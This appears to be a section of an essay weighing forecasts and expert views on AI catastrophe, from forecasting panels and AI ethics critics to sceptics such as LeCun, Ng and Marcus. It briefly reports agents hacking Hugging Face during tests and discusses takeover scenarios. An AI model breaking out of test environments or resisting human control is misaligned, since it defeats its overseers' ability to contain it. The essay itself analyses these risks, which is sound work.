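The panel's experts gave their own estimates of the risk of catastrophe in May and June 2026. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses the tournament's definition of catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. FRI asked the experts to imagine slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The unconditional figure comes from FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also reports forecasts by four leading AI models.

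| Date | Forecasters | Event by 2100 | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2.1% |
| 2022 | AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 12% |
| 2023 | Selected sceptics | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 0.12% |
| 2023 | Selected concerned specialists | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 20% |
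| 2026 | LEAP experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 5% |
| 2026 | LEAP experts, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2% |
| 2026 | LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 10% |
| 2026 | Four AI models | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 12.3% |

The 2026 experts gave less than half the probability that the tournament's AI experts did in 2022. The two groups were made up of different people, so the difference does not show that anyone became less worried. It does suggest that a broader panel gives a lower estimate, as critics of the community would predict. The AI models cannot substitute for an independent group, because they learned from text that includes the community's writing.

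The LEAP experts' estimate for 2100 is five times higher if AI progresses rapidly than if it progresses slowly, so anyone who was confident because they expected slow progress has a reason to reconsider. The survey also closed on 10 June 2026, before some of the year's most surprising results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had reported that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes.

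People worried about AI catastrophe did not predict that either. Todd (2026), a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who expected faster progress than most of the LEAP panel, admits in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* to having given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, experts less, and that only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Forecasters did better in some other areas. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for several benchmarks were close, though the one for a cybersecurity test was 20 percentage points too low. By Todd's account, most forecasters were also right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now, which fits the sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly even when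 technology changes quickly.

Some LEAP members had another reason for confidence. They expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause a disaster killing at least 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2050. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, so governments can evidently act quickly. But this doesn't show whether they would act effectively against a system that resisted them, and no benchmark score can show that either.

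### AI ethics scholars

Scholars of AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour, differ from the AI safety community more visibly than the forecasters, who differed mainly in their habits of thought. Many of the best-known ethics scholars are women, and several are Black. They are also better placed than clergy to notice a technical mistake. Timnit Gebru, for example, was born in Ethiopia and trained in computer vision. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time, and of lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time.

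Gebru and three co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, responded within days to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter. They objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted regulators to make companies answer for the products they had chosen to build.

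In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller call the best-known objection the distraction argument. On this view, a fixation on unlikely disasters takes money, talent and attention away from harms that already fall mostly on marginalised people, whose claims to justice have to wait until speculative dangers are dealt with. Safety researchers often reply that ethicists' demands for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a system, and Roytburg and Miller do not side with either group.

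The distraction argument is about priorities, so it can be right even if the probability of catastrophe is 5%. A person might reasonably spend a career on wrongful arrests caused by face recognition while thinking that extinction is possible. The argument also includes a testable claim. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make people less concerned about immediate harms, which counts against the claim as it applies to public attention. Their experiments did not test whether research grants would otherwise have gone to ethicists.

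Other objections challenge the belief itself. Bender and Gebru argued in 2021 that a language model stitches together patterns from its training text without understanding them. If such systems can never do more, talk of their taking control is a category mistake and flatters the companies that sell them. AI's mathematical discoveries have made this a much weaker reason for dismissing the danger. The argument for catastrophe depends on what machines can do, so denying that a machine understands its proofs, as the Vatican would, does not answer it.

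Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have also traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a family of movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that they connect with eugenics. Torres wrote about existential risk from within the community before turning against it, so at least one of its harshest critics knows its arguments well. But this history is not evidence that a very capable machine would be easy to control.

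Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and a language model to identify them. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83% of collaborations were within one field. About 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the fields, so those connections depend on a few people.

The method may make the fields look somewhat more separate than they are. By the paper's classification, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. "Safety" also covered work on making today's systems robust, whose authors may never have thought about extinction. Two scholars can also read each other carefully without ever writing a paper together, so the figures are better evidence of research habits than of who has heard which argument.

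They also suggest that homogeneity is a problem on both sides. AI ethicists share a literature, much of it critical theory and studies of science and society, from which they learn to ask who benefits from a technology. A scholar with this training could be expected to treat billionaires' warnings about extinction as self-serving, whatever the warnings' merits. Ethicists also compete with safety researchers for influence, and anyone who has spent years documenting present harms has a reason to resist a claim that something else matters more. These pressures make the ethicists' dissent more predictable, but they don't show that it is wrong.

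In the debate over homogeneity, the ethicists' dissent counts most against the idea that any technically able person who hears the case for concern about AI catastrophe will accept it. It is weaker evidence that the danger is negligible, because most of these scholars never gave a probability, and those who mainly object to the community's priorities have not denied that catastrophe is possible.

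### LeCun, Ng and Marcus

Yann LeCun is a better-controlled comparison. He shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, knows the same technology, and belongs to the same generation of mostly male computer scientists, but he reached the opposite conclusion about AI catastrophe.

His position has hardly softened. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he had no worries about the summer's incidents either, including the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", blamed "leaky and horribly designed" test environments, and called the incidents entirely preventable.

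LeCun meant this as reassurance, but it also fairly describes Wiener and Russell's worry that machines would faithfully pursue badly chosen goals. They disagree about whether engineers will keep building adequate barriers as systems become more capable, and LeCun thinks they will. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to the Korean news site iNews24, he said that with proper standards AI development would be safer than building jet aircraft. He also argued that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over.

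In the same remarks, LeCun said that today's AI merely replays knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The exception is notable because those two subjects make up a large part of AI research, and I. J. Good's intelligence explosion begins with machines that can improve machines. LeCun could reply that designing a mind also requires an understanding of the physical world, which he thinks language models lack. He is probably right that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, but few people in the AI safety community would dispute that, since their fear is about later systems.

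LeCun has a stake in this debate, as his opponents do. His company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on, and it will do better if customers and investors think those models are limited. He also makes the homogeneity charge bluntly, calling effective altruism "super toxic" and saying that many people in AI safety have an agenda. That charge might explain the views of some Anthropic staff, but it doesn't explain Hinton's or Turing's well.

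Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning laboratory and now invests in AI companies, has been a sceptic since at least 2015, when he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he dismissed the latest warnings as science fiction and a publicity campaign meant to influence regulation, as he had at a Senate forum in 2023. His suspicion about companies' motives is reasonable, because companies sometimes favour rules that would burden their smaller rivals. But it does not apply to Bengio, a university professor, or to the company employees who asked the White House to slow their own employers down.

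Ng's consistency suggests that he isn't following a crowd, since he formed his view before the community's outreach became widespread, and neither fashion nor famous colleagues have changed it. But his comparison with Mars depended on the dangerous technology being far away, and he has kept the same conclusion even though that technology is much closer than it was in 2015.

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long argued that the AI industry exaggerates what its systems can do. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks, but he thinks a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made things worse. He was answering Jacob Coxon's suggestion that humanity might not survive the next five years. The LEAP experts are much closer to Marcus than to Coxon on that narrow point, since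 they put the chance of AI killing even a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%.

Marcus has been less reliable about the pace of progress. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid advances in AI mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". It came true in little more than a year. Marcus could still be right about extinction, because solving a hard problem is very different from seizing power. But LeCun, Ng and Marcus are no better qualified than Hinton and Bengio to judge where AI is going, and it has recently advanced faster than the sceptics assumed.
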